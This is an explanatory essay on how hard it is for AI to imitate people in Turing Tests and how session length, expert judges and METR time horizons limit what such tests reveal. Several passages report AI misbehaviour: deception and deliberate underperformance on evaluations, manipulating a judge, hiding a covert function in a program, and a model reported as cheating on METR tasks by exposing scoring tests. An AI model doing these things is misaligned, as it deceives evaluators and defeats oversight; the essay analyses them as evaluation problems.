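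## Why imitating a person can be harder than matching one

The breadth argument applies when the comparison human changes with the subject. In the detection and copy versions, the AI may have to pass as only one person, who might know little. It may still need abilities that this person lacks, because it has to reproduce the person's limits and hide anything it does better.

### The right mistake

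After about 30 seconds, the respondent in Turing's dialogue gives the sum of 34,957 and 70,764 as 105,621 instead of 105,721. A person who forgot to carry the 1 from the tens column would get 16 instead of 17 in the hundreds column, and so reach exactly this answer. If a machine answered 483,112, no judge would mistake that for a slip in addition.

To imitate a person, the machine has to take about as long as a person would, make the kinds of errors people make, and make them about as often as people do. Someone who gets nine sums out of ten right will get twenty in a row right only about one time in eight, so a machine that never made a mistake would soon look suspicious.

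In *Normality and the Turing Test*, Kabbach (2025) calls it "quite a scientific challenge" to find out which mistakes are normal. Kabbach also thinks language models are unlikely to pass because developers train them to perform exceptionally well, and nobody wants an assistant that makes spelling mistakes. Kabbach accepts that developers could train a model on human errors, but they have little reason to.

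This prediction looks wrong for short sessions. GPT-4.5 passed the five-minute trials by Jones and Bergen with a persona and failed without one. The model had the same abilities in both conditions, so it failed without the persona mostly because it wasn't disguised as a person.

Judges can look for too much ability as well as too little. The types of questions Jones and Bergen identified included specialist questions that few people could answer and messages in languages other than English. Both can expose an AI that doesn't hide what it knows. Judges also asked about the participant's surroundings, such as what was at the bottom right of the screen, and an AI may have to bluff to answer.

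Rahimov and colleagues object that a study which gave its AI backstories, slang and deliberate delays was measuring deception, not the AI's raw ability to converse. That is a reasonable complaint about a test of intelligence. But a machine that is faster and better informed than people can't pass a detection test without some deception. (The same skill would let it hold back in an evaluation of its abilities.)

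### Shusaku and the pocket calculator

In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), claimed more generally that imitating someone exactly takes more ability than outdoing them. In MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, he used the example of Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese Go master. He thought it would be harder to build a program whose games a scholar couldn't tell from Shusaku's than to build one that could beat him. He also pointed out that a human is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. Turing had made much the same point about a man posing as a machine.

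Yudkowsky concluded that a realistic AI able to pass "the strong version of the Turing Test" would probably be "smarter than any human on Earth", because it would need all the human capabilities as well as its own. He then limited this to capabilities one human can demonstrate to another during the test. He was criticising a plan for safe AI by Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, and Christiano replied "Totally agree". According to a newsletter summary of the argument by Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, exact imitation of a human is harder to create than superintelligence. The summary is quoted in the comments on LessWrong's copy of *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*.

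The Go example is persuasive because there are fewer ways to play like Shusaku than to beat him. If three moves would all win, a stronger program can play any of them, but an imitator has to play the one Shusaku would have chosen. However, the example applies to the copy version of the test. In the detection version, the AI can invent its own character, which gives it far more ways to succeed, since any ordinary person passes as human without trying.

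The machine's own capabilities also matter. Someone with a calculator has all their own abilities plus the calculator's, but nobody would call the pair smarter than everyone on Earth. Yudkowsky's conclusion is more plausible for AI models like today's, which already know about far more subjects than any one person. If such a model also had every ability a person can show in a chat, it would probably surpass everyone.

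GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute test without being smarter than any human on Earth, so Yudkowsky's claim applies only to long sessions with demanding judges. The test doesn't refute that claim, because its judges mostly made small talk and gave the comparison humans little chance to show what they could do.

A more intelligent judge only has an advantage if there is something wrong with the imitation. A person with an IQ of 100, for example, has no trouble convincing a judge with an IQ of 160 that they are human. Some people nevertheless think that the AI also has to be more intelligent than its judges. In one online discussion, someone argued that two people with IQs of 160 should usually be able to expose an AI with an IQ of 150, and that even judges with an IQ of 150 could probably do it, because the AI has the extra work of simulating a human.

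### Questions that take a lifetime to answer

In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the cognitive scientist Robert French argued that a machine could pass only if it had experienced the world as humans do. He proposed "subcognitive" questions, whose answers depend on associations that people form unconsciously over a lifetime.

One kind uses reaction times. People recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread" rather than "dog". The day before the test, the judge times a group of people on many such words. During the test, both participants do the same task, and the judge picks as human the one whose times are closer to the group's average. But these differences are fractions of a second, so a chat that delivers whole messages would not show them.

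Another kind of question asks for a rating from 0 to 10. "Flugblogs" would be a dreadful name for a breakfast cereal because it calls up words like "ugh" and "blob", but "Flugly" might suit a teddy bear because it suggests "snugly" and "cuddly". Both names are invented, so a machine can't look them up. If critics object to invented words, the judge can ask how good dry leaves are as hiding places. French suggests about 4, because children hide in piles of leaves, a use that no definition of dry leaves mentions. Other questions in his list ask about pens as weapons and grand pianos as wheelbarrows.

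French thought such questions could even reveal what kind of body a participant has. Someone with eyes on their knees would experience long trousers, bicycles and crowded hallways very differently, and so would form different associations that a judge could detect. *Peeking behind the screen* (French, 2000) makes the same claim about physical differences in general. If the claim is right, the teleprinter does not separate the physical from the intellectual as sharply as Turing hoped.

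Unlike Yudkowsky, French did not conclude that a machine would have to be smarter than humans to pass. He imagined an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Its philosophers certify a machine as able to fly only if they can't tell it from a seagull on radar. Helicopters and bats fail this test, and French thought an extremely intelligent machine could fail the Turing Test in the same way. In his view, the machine lacks a human life, and living one would not make it more intelligent than other people.

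In 2001, the computer scientist Peter Turney claimed that a simple program could find human-like answers to subcognitive questions by counting how often words occurred together on 350 million web pages. French's reply, *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, reports that the program failed even on simple questions of this kind because it ignored context and how the words in a question were related. It adds that a clever judge could expose the program even if it could answer many such questions.

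Modern language models take account of context and learn from far more text. Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experiences were among the least effective, which is evidence against French, at least for short sessions. Segersven and Henttonen cite a trial among rock climbers that is some evidence for him, since the model could not talk convincingly about the bodily side of climbing. A model can learn associations that people write down, such as children hiding in leaves, but it may do worse with those that people rarely put into words.

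French's scoring rule could also help a machine. The judge decides that the human is whichever participant's ratings are closer to the group's average. Suppose a real person's ratings typically differ from that average by 2 points, and an AI can estimate it to within 1 point. Over fifty questions, the AI will almost certainly be closer, so the judge will pick it. A better judge would also check whether the ratings differ from the average as much as a real person's do. To pass that check, the AI would have to invent a person with a few odd opinions and answer consistently with them.

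### Predicting a writer

Language models learn by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can take much more intelligence than writing it. He was responding to people who infer that a model trained on human writing can't become more intelligent than the humans who wrote it.

He suggested that somewhere on the internet there is probably a list of products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves. Whoever wrote it could start with 241 and 373 and multiply them to get 89,893. A model that reads the list from left to right sees 89,893 first and has to work out that 241 and 373 come next. A computer can instantly multiply primes that are hundreds of digits long, but finding them from their product is so hard that widely used encryption has relied on that difficulty.

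Yudkowsky similarly argued that predicting which mistake someone will make requires knowing that person very well. He compared a model that can do this to an actress who plays you and correctly guesses your errors, but isn't as error-prone as you are. Turing's machine would be like the actress if it computed the right total but deliberately gave the wrong one.

Christiano agreed that models could eventually become much smarter than humans by learning to predict, but he objected to judging them by how hard it is to predict perfectly. In his analogy, you play rock paper scissors and see your opponent's next move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a program that wins a third of its games has done nothing impressive. Christiano also pointed out that a model might do its most useful thinking by copying the steps that humans take, in which case it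 would be clever because it predicts people.

Another commenter doubted that a model trained only on human chess games would play better than humans. The commenter argued that it would use its capacity to model the players, and that a program built to win, such as Stockfish, would beat it easily. Tom Shlomi answered that texts often give the outcome before the events that led to it. If each game record named the winner first, someone could prompt a good enough predictor with a win for White, and it might then play better than any human.

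Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, objected to Yudkowsky's claim that the models' task is harder than being human. He argued that brains also predict their sensory input, and that task has no upper limit on difficulty either. How a system uses its limited resources matters more. The easiest way to predict someone's systematic errors is often to reproduce the process that causes them. Random errors are more like lottery numbers, and it makes no sense to spend resources trying to predict them.

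If Kulveit is right, a machine could give the wrong answer in Turing's example without first computing the right one. It could add column by column, as people do, and sometimes fail to carry.

Yudkowsky's prime-number example is about training and doesn't apply to the Turing Test. A judge can send both participants the product of two enormous primes and ask for its factors, but the comparison human can't find them, so the AI should also say it doesn't know, even if it could factor the number. If the judge instead asks each participant to make up a product and then reveal its factors, the AI can choose the primes first, as a person would. It would have to factor the number only if it took over from a real person who had sent the product but not yet the primes, which none of the three strong versions requires.

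Yudkowsky's own post supports this distinction. His second example is a list of hashes, each followed by the text it came from. A hash is a code that is easy to compute from a text and extremely hard to reverse. He notes that producing entries typical enough to fool a detector would be far easier than predicting the real ones. A judge in the detection version is this kind of detector and accepts any reply a human might have written. Even the Strong Form requires only the right distribution of replies.

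### An emulated brain

The most complete way to reproduce the process would be to emulate one person's brain. Suppose engineers had a program that did everything that brain does, at the same speed, and connected it to a chat window. The program would forget to carry digits in arithmetic as often as the person does. It would also have the person's memories of hiding in leaves and fail to solve the same puzzles.

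In the copy version, the emulation would pass as that person, at least until different experiences had made the two noticeably different. In the detection version, it would seem as human as the original, and even a cleverer judge would find no flaw. The emulation would need no ability that the person lacks, so imitating a human does not always take superhuman ability.

Turing's paper contains much of the argument that such a machine is possible. He considered machines that jump from one distinct state to another, such as a wheel that clicks round. A digital computer with the right program and enough storage and speed can mimic any of them so well that an interrogator can't tell which is which. He admitted that a brain isn't a machine of this kind, because a tiny change in a nerve impulse can have a large effect, but he didn't think this would help the interrogator. He gave the example of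 a differential analyser, a machine that calculates with continuous quantities. If someone asks it for π, its answers vary slightly. A digital computer can imitate it by choosing at random from several values near 3.14, with suitable probabilities.

Emulating a brain might take enormous computing power, but this would not make the emulated person more intelligent. The hardware could add two numbers instantly, but the emulated person could not use that ability and would have to add them as people normally do.

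Yudkowsky's phrase "realistic AI we build" allows for this exception. He meant an AI that learns to imitate people from examples. He argued that it would need to be able to represent whole human brains to imitate people perfectly, and he thought this would make it a superintelligence. That may be true of the learning system, but the copy it produces could still be an ordinary person. Engineers who copied a person by scanning their brain might not need such a system at all.

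His claim is much stronger for a machine built unlike a human. Such a machine can't rely on having human limits, so it has to know what they are and hide its own strengths. The claim is also strong for a machine that must play anyone on request. To pass as a grandmaster for a whole game of chess, it has to play like one, which an emulation of someone who barely knows the rules could not do. The table compares what different machines would need.

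| Machine | To pass as some human | To pass as one given person | To pass as anyone on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation of one person | Only that person's abilities | Only that person's abilities, if it is an emulation of the right person | More abilities than any one person has |
| One emulation for every person | One person's abilities | One person's abilities | Everyone's abilities, but no superhuman emulation |
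| AI built unlike a human | Whatever human abilities the judge can test, and concealment | That person's abilities and faults, and concealment | Everyone's abilities and faults, and concealment |

The Strong Form allows a different machine for each person, so it could be true even if no machine surpassed the person it copied.

### When the imitator is weaker or stronger

Real AI systems are better than people at some things and worse at others. Christiano's *Against mimicry*, a post on the explanatory website Arbital, examines what happens when such a system tries to imitate someone. In its example, a human stacks blocks in about 3 seconds and succeeds 95 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, the pile collapses after the second block. A robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs 10 seconds. It can knock them over just as the human does.

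If the robot stacks the blocks slowly, it never does what the human does, whereas if it always fails, it matches the human the 5 per cent of the time that the human fails. Christiano argued that always failing is therefore the best imitation by many natural measures, even though the robot's owner would prefer it to stack the blocks slowly.

This depends somewhat on the measure. Suppose a judge sees one attempt, equally likely to be the human's or the robot's, and has to say whose it was. The best possible judge is always right if the robot always stacks slowly, and right 97.5 per cent of the time if the robot always fails. But the judge would also be right 97.5 per cent of the time if the robot failed only 5 per cent of the time, as often as the human, and otherwise stacked slowly. The robot still has an incentive to copy the human's failures, but under this measure it gains nothing by failing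 more often than the human.

Turing's respondent may be doing something similar when it declines to write a sonnet. A clumsy sonnet would probably beat a refusal in the preference version. In the detection version, however, an AI can do well by failing at things that people also fail at, so passing with an undemanding judge may be weak evidence of its abilities.

Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes a way to make imitation easier. Christiano proposes a game with a human, Hugh, an AI, Arthur, and a second AI, Eva, as the judge. Hugh has to complete a task while trying to pass as Arthur, and Arthur tries to pass as Hugh. If they succeed, Eva can't tell them apart, and Arthur has learned to do the task in a way that both can manage.

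In this game, Arthur needs only the abilities he shares with Hugh, which Christiano calls the "intersection" of the two. There may be few of these. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, they share no way of moving. In a strict detection test, the comparison human, unlike Hugh, tries to show the judge things that the AI can't imitate, so Yudkowsky's AI needs all the human abilities in addition to its own.

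Christiano noted that training of this kind works only if the judge and the imitator are roughly equally capable. If the judge is far more capable, it catches everything the imitator tries, and the imitator has little to learn from. If the judge is far less capable, it accepts poor imitations. He also warned that an AI might be able to manipulate a person without being able to imitate one. Such an AI could pass a Turing Test by manipulating the judge.

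An AI that is much more capable than the judge could also hide differences that matter. Yudkowsky's example in the MIRI post is a program that solves Rubik's Cubes but also uses the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. A judge can easily check that the program solves the puzzle, but would find it much harder to check that it does nothing else. If the judge asked both participants for a Rubik's Cube solver and couldn't find the hidden function in the AI's version, the AI could pass even though no honest programmer would have written that program.

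## What a limited session can reveal

The judge might have found the hidden function in the Rubik's Cube program if given a month to read it line by line. But because every session ends, a pass is evidence only about the abilities the judge had time to test.

### Pose, solve, check

To pass, an AI must be able to solve any problem that a human can pose, solve and have checked within the session. Suppose the judge asks both participants to prove that infinitely many prime numbers leave a remainder of 3 on division by 4. A mathematician needs perhaps ten minutes to write the proof, and a judge who knows the subject can check it in five. An AI that can't write the proof loses the turn in the preference version and gives the judge a clue in the detection version.

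The comparison human has to be the one who solves the problem, because an AI competing with a florist can decline to attempt a proof, just as the florist would. A single failure also affects only one turn, so the principle is strict only if the judge keeps returning to the kind of problem the AI can't solve.

Checking a solution is often much easier than finding one, so judges can test abilities they lack themselves. Anyone can check a finished sudoku, or run a program to see whether it works. Legal advice is harder to check, because the judge may need a second lawyer, or several years, to find out whether it was good.

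In one online dispute, a participant took the principle to an extreme, arguing that if some people with PhDs can solve AI alignment and others can verify the solution, then an AI that can't solve it would fail a Turing Test against people with PhDs. An opponent replied that solving it would take too long, that nobody knows how to verify a solution reliably, and that some people with PhDs couldn't solve it either.

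The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends entirely on the "if" condition. Nobody has solved alignment, so the comparison human would fail too, and the judge would learn nothing from the AI's failure. The first participant accepted that a test with shorter time limits and fewer people would be more feasible. They also argued that, as in mathematics, showing that a solution works is part of solving the problem. But a solution to alignment is harder to check than a proof, which a mathematician can check line by line, because it has to hold for the behaviour of powerful AI in situations that nobody has tried, and researchers don't agree on what would establish that.

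Asking an AI to solve the alignment problem would be a poor test of discovery even if humans had already solved it. By the time a human could explain the solution in two hours, it would probably have been published, and the AI might have read it.

### What an expert brings to the session

A short session reveals more than its length suggests because the human brings decades of learning to it. For example, a radiologist who spots a tumour in ten seconds has spent years learning to do so.

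In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposes grading AI by how much time human experts get for a task. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. The AI has no time limit. The table gives some of his examples.

| Time for the expert | Tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Answering trivia questions, recognising objects in pictures |
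| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text, justifying an opinion |
| 1 hour | Sitting an exam, giving a legal opinion, learning the rules of a new game |
| 1 day | Reviewing a scientific paper, negotiating a deal, becoming good at a new game |
| 1 month | Founding a startup, becoming proficient in a new field |
| 1 year | Almost everything |

Ngo describes superhuman systems by specifying a number of people as well as a time. A (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n humans working together for time t, and he usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI. In 2023, he thought existing systems were 1-second AGIs, close to being 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years away from being 1-hour AGIs.

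The time t doesn't include the time the expert spent learning beforehand. One commenter on the post had spent a month or two working out how to design an unusual type of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. After that, if someone suggested a weaker laser, the commenter could immediately list what would get better and worse. An AI could not have read about such a device on the internet. The commenter suggested asking a leading physicist to pose and then answer a question about string theory that no AI could answer.

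Ngo objected that asking about exactly what one expert has been studying makes the comparison unfair, because GPT-4 would probably know things about lidar in general that this expert didn't. An AI could likewise ask a question that no human could answer in one second.

An adversarial judge may choose questions that favour the human, so the commenter's method is legitimate in a strong Turing Test. But a question that depends on unpublished notes tests only whether a participant has read them. The judge would learn more by describing the device to both participants and asking how a weaker laser would affect it. The expert could still answer in seconds, and the AI would have the same facts to reason from.

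### Teaching something new

The judge can also remove most of the advantage either participant has from prior knowledge by teaching both of them something invented for the session. Suppose the judge invents a language in which *tol* means dog, *mire* means child and *sak* means see. The verb comes first, then the subject, and doubling the verb puts it in the past, so *saksak mire tol* means "the child saw the dog". Anyone who has followed this can translate "the dog sees the child" as *sak tol mire*. The judge can then add rules until one participant starts to make mistakes.

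This problem meets all the principle's conditions. The judge can pose it in a minute, a person can solve it, and the judge knows the answer because the judge made the rules.

On Ngo's scale, a two-hour session is long enough to learn the rules of a new game but not to become good at it. The best AI systems now do well at that level. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games suggests that an invented board game would no longer reveal it as an AI.

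The judge can't test learning that takes months. The lidar designer imagined giving someone a machine unlike anything on the internet and letting them take it apart and rebuild it for weeks, until they understood it well enough to suggest improvements. Another commenter pointed out that higher mathematics and surgery take more than a year to learn. An AI that could do every existing job but couldn't learn new ones would still leave work for humans, and a two-hour session would not reveal that limitation.

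The lidar designer predicted that language models would never be able to do a month of original research on such a device. That now looks too confident. The designer also gave new fields of mathematics as an example, and OpenAI reports that Astra has helped solve long-standing open mathematical problems. But those results took work outside any chat session, and a judge with two hours could not have discovered that Astra was capable of them.

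A test of lasting memory is easier to add. In a single session, the judge can only check whether the AI remembers at the end what was said at the start. To test memory over several days, an organiser could teach the AI the invented language on Monday and ask for another translation on Friday.

### How evidence builds up

In the detection version, a longer session helps the judge even if no single reply reveals much. Suppose a guess based on any one exchange would be right 55 per cent of the time. The judge writes down a guess after each exchange and, at the end, chooses the participant they guessed more often.

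After n exchanges, right guesses outnumber wrong ones by 0.1 × n on average, while chance typically moves that lead up or down by about √n. After 5 exchanges, the average lead is half a guess and the typical fluctuation is more than two, so the verdict is little better than a single guess. After 120 exchanges, the average lead is 12 and the typical fluctuation is about 11. The table shows how often the final verdict is right if the guesses are independent and the judge breaks ties by coin toss.

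| Each guess is right | 5 exchanges | 15 exchanges | 120 exchanges | Exchanges needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% of the time | 41% | 35% | 14% | Never reached |
| 52% | 54% | 56% | 67% | About 1,700 |
| 55% | 59% | 65% | 86% | About 270 |
| 60% | 68% | 79% | 99% | About 65 |

If a judge has one exchange a minute and guesses correctly from a single exchange 55 per cent of the time, the judge's overall verdict will be right 59 per cent of the time after the customary five minutes and 86 per cent after the two hours that Barnett and Kurzweil require. Reaching 95 per cent would take about four and a half hours.

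In the top row, the judge's guesses are slightly worse than chance, perhaps because the judge takes slang as a sign of a human, so a longer session makes the verdict more likely to be wrong. Most judges in San Diego chose GPT-4.5 over the real person, and two hours of the same small talk might only have made them more confident in that choice.

Assuming that the guesses are independent is also generous, because the same habits of style affect every reply. If the guesses have a correlation of just 0.05 with each other, 120 exchanges give the judge only as much information as about 17 independent ones, and the judge is right about 66 per cent of the time. A longer session could not raise that above about 67 per cent. A judge can reduce the correlation by changing the subject and the type of question often.

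A good judge wouldn't weigh every exchange equally. An expert on AI failures would probably expose a system by catching a single blunder that no human would make. If each question has a 2 per cent chance of producing such a blunder, the chance of seeing at least one is about 10 per cent in 5 exchanges and 91 per cent in 120.

In a session of fixed length, more exchanges mean less time for each. A judge who fits 120 exchanges into two hours has a minute for each question and answer, so the session tests only what Ngo would call 1-minute abilities. Five 24-minute tasks would test more demanding abilities, but the judge would need about a 72 per cent chance of guessing correctly on each task to be right 86 per cent of the time overall.

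### A table of every conversation

The length of the test also matters to McCarthy and Shannon's objection that a machine could pass by looking up every reply. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described how such a machine could work in a test of fixed length. It stores every possible conversation of up to an hour in which the machine's part sounds like a sensible person's. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it and types the second sentence of one of them. It then looks for conversations that begin with those two sentences and the judge's next one, and so on.

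In a variant, the programmers store one sensible reply to anything the judge could say at each point in the conversation, perhaps the reply Block's fictional Aunt Bertha would give. Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, passing the test can't prove intelligence, because intelligence also depends on how the machine produces its replies.

In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) notes that such a program could pass only if the session had a fixed time limit, since otherwise no table would be long enough. The judges must also not compare notes, because they might notice that every conversation came from the same table. The timing of replies could also expose the program. A person would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so the table has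 to store a time for every character the program prints.

McDermott grants that such a machine is conceivable but rejects Block's conclusion about it. Suppose cognitive scientists had written a program that models a human mind. An automatic procedure could convert it into a table of replies, much as programmers make software faster by computing results in advance. The table would be an optimised version of the model, so anyone who credits the model with intelligence should credit the table too. On this view, people focus on the simple lookup program and overlook the table, which is where any intelligence would be.

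This makes Block's verdict less obvious, but a defender of Block could answer that all the thinking happened during the conversion and that the table only replays it. McDermott's more useful point for anyone running a test is that many people draw the wrong lesson from Block when they conclude that clever programmers will always have tricks for faking intelligence. Block's table contains no tricks and works only because it has a reply to everything.

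Shieber instead accepts that the table would not be intelligent, but shows that the universe is too small to store it. If each cube with sides of the smallest length in physics, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, could hold one bit, a cubic metre would hold 10¹⁰⁵ bits. He estimates that the universe has a volume of at most 10⁷⁹ cubic metres, so it could store at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰.

English text carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of things the judge might have said. After about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say, there are more possibilities than the estimated number of bits the universe can store. If that estimate were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the judge would need 4,000 characters, or 800 words, which still take less than five minutes to say. Later work in physics lowers the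 estimate to about 10¹²⁰ bits, so fewer than 670 characters would be enough.

People type more slowly than they talk, but at forty words a minute a judge could type 140 words in three and a half minutes and 800 in 20 minutes, both well within a two-hour session. Even the five-minute trials in San Diego came close. Messages there were limited to 300 characters, so a judge who filled three would have typed more than 670 characters.

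A smaller table could still succeed by luck if the judge happened to ask only what it covered. Shieber compares the test to throwing darts at a board to estimate how much of it is red. Suppose a machine can reply sensibly in at most half of all possible conversations. The chance that it replies sensibly in more than three quarters of k randomly chosen conversations is less than e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

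A lookup table would do far worse than half. Once the judge has typed 1,000 characters, a table with 10²⁰⁰ entries covers only about one possibility in 10¹⁰¹. But judges don't choose at random, and a table of common openings might work for a while against a judge who always asks about the weather. Shieber's argument, like Dennett's, works only if judges use their freedom to ask anything.

Shieber claims only to have answered Block, and leaves open whether some other argument shows that the test is insufficient. He also points out that a pass is proof only for the judge, because someone who reads the transcript can't know whether the judge arranged the questions with the programmers beforehand.

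The judge also cannot be sure who is answering. Block described a man who plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. Similarly, a machine could forward the judge's questions to a hidden person and return the answers. The judge would then be testing the hidden person, and asking more questions would not help. The organisers therefore have to check what the machine is connected to.

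### Time horizons

A table can't explain the success of current AI, but a judge with two hours still needs to know how hard the tasks that fit into that time are. The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI's time horizon as the length of task it has a given chance of completing, where length is the time a human expert needs.

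METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the human time. The 50 per cent horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the AI a 50 per cent chance of success. It measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works.

The horizons have grown quickly. Cotra forecast in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours by early March (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* quotes METR's estimates for the best models of February and March. For the autumn, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's report on METR's latest update.

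| AI | Period | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours (5.3 to 66) | – |
| Best public models | February–March 2026 | About 12 hours (5 to 61) | About 1.5 hours |
| Companies' internal models | February–March 2026 | Probably 16 hours or more | Probably 3 to 4 hours |
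| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week | – |

According to Faisal, the horizon is still doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow from a working week in November to roughly a month of work by the following summer.

The exact figures are much less certain than the trend. Most of them come from a suite of 228 tasks. METR (2026) doubled the suite's number of long tasks in January, but only 31 tasks take humans eight hours or longer, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used a new suite with longer tasks, but most of the human times for those tasks are estimates.

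*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take a human 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but rises steadily beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

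If other subjects are like software, a judge with two hours who replaces 2-minute tasks with 24-minute ones makes the test barely harder for the AI and gets 5 results instead of 60. The tasks that would be much harder take several hours, so they don't fit into the session.

A time horizon longer than the session doesn't guarantee a pass. GPT-5 had a time horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An adversarial judge who knew which tasks it always failed could have set only those.

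### Work that nobody can quickly check

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. Developers can train AI most easily on this kind of work, because training by trial and error needs a quick way to tell success from failure. Tasks that fit the pose-solve-check principle are of the same kind, so a limited session is best at testing the abilities in which current AI is strongest.

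AI does worse where people have to judge the result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two new tasks from the November update. In one, AI models designed new evaluations for METR, whose staff found none useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. Faisal sees progress even here. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

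A judge could ask both participants to design an evaluation, but might have to spend weeks running both designs to know which was better. Experienced researchers can often tell sooner, as METR's staff did. This is a strong reason for the preference version to use experts as judges as well as opponents.

Ordinary work also differs from tidy tasks because it depends on knowing the project and the people. METR's human completion times come from contractors who are new to the task, so they resemble a new employee's times more than an experienced one's. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six leading models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

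The writer and investor Ramez Naam tried to measure the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. The 80 per cent horizons for real work were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Those extrapolated from METR's chart were roughly nine and six hours, which Naam calculated to be 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation, since Naam inferred those horizons from other benchmark scores. But even if the gap were a third as large, success on tidy tasks in a session would be a poor guide to success at work.

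### Rare errors and hidden methods

A session can establish that an AI usually succeeds, but not that it almost always does. The tasks an AI can manage get much shorter as the required reliability rises. The best public models of early 2026 had a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours but an 80 per cent horizon of an hour and a half. A curve of METR's type through both points would give a 95 per cent horizon of about nine minutes and a 99 per cent horizon of less than one minute. These last two figures are extrapolations, and METR says it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, to measure a 99 per cent horizon properly.

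If an AI makes no mistakes in 120 independent exchanges, its true error rate could still be as high as 2.5 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. A person might not notice that error rate in an afternoon's chat, but at that rate a service that answers a million questions a day would make 25,000 mistakes daily.

The judge also can't see how the AI produced its replies. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use for scoring. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR could find this because it reviewed the runs, but a judge who saw only the final answers would have mistaken the runs for successes. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected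 at least 16 per cent of apparent successes by AI systems, according to Metavert.

It is even harder for a Turing Test to show how an AI behaves when nobody is watching, because a judge is always present and the AI usually knows it. The judge can describe a situation in which the AI could steal or lie undetected, but learns only what the AI says it would do.

### Weeks of work in two hours

An AI can do far more work in a limited session than a human can. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete, partly because they can often write a program in one go and have less to look up. An AI five times as fast as an expert could do ten hours of the expert's work in a two-hour session. Ten copies could do 100 hours of it, or two and a half working weeks, if the work divides into independent parts.

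Such output is not evidence of a long time horizon. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. Most of the weeks-long work that fits into a session this way is broad and shallow, such as checking 400 contracts for the same clause. Extra copies help much less with debugging a complex system, because each repair reveals the next problem.

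AI is also slow at some tasks. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra needs roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, the test of computer use, down from about 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a two-hour session, GPT-6 Astra would have time for only about three such tasks.

In the preference version, the AI can win turns by being faster. If the judge asks which of 400 contracts allow early termination, a lawyer with twenty minutes might read five of them carefully, while the AI could return a complete list with the relevant clauses. The judge would choose the AI even if the lawyer's five answers were slightly better. In the detection version, the same list would expose the AI at once, so it has to say, as the lawyer would, that 400 contracts are far too many to read in twenty minutes.

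## How AI work fares against expert work in blind comparisons

Nobody has yet run Schrittwieser's test in full. In the closest studies, an AI and human experts do the same work. In some of these, a judge chooses between the two results, which gives something close to a win rate. In others, the researchers score the AI and the experts separately.

### How GDPval works

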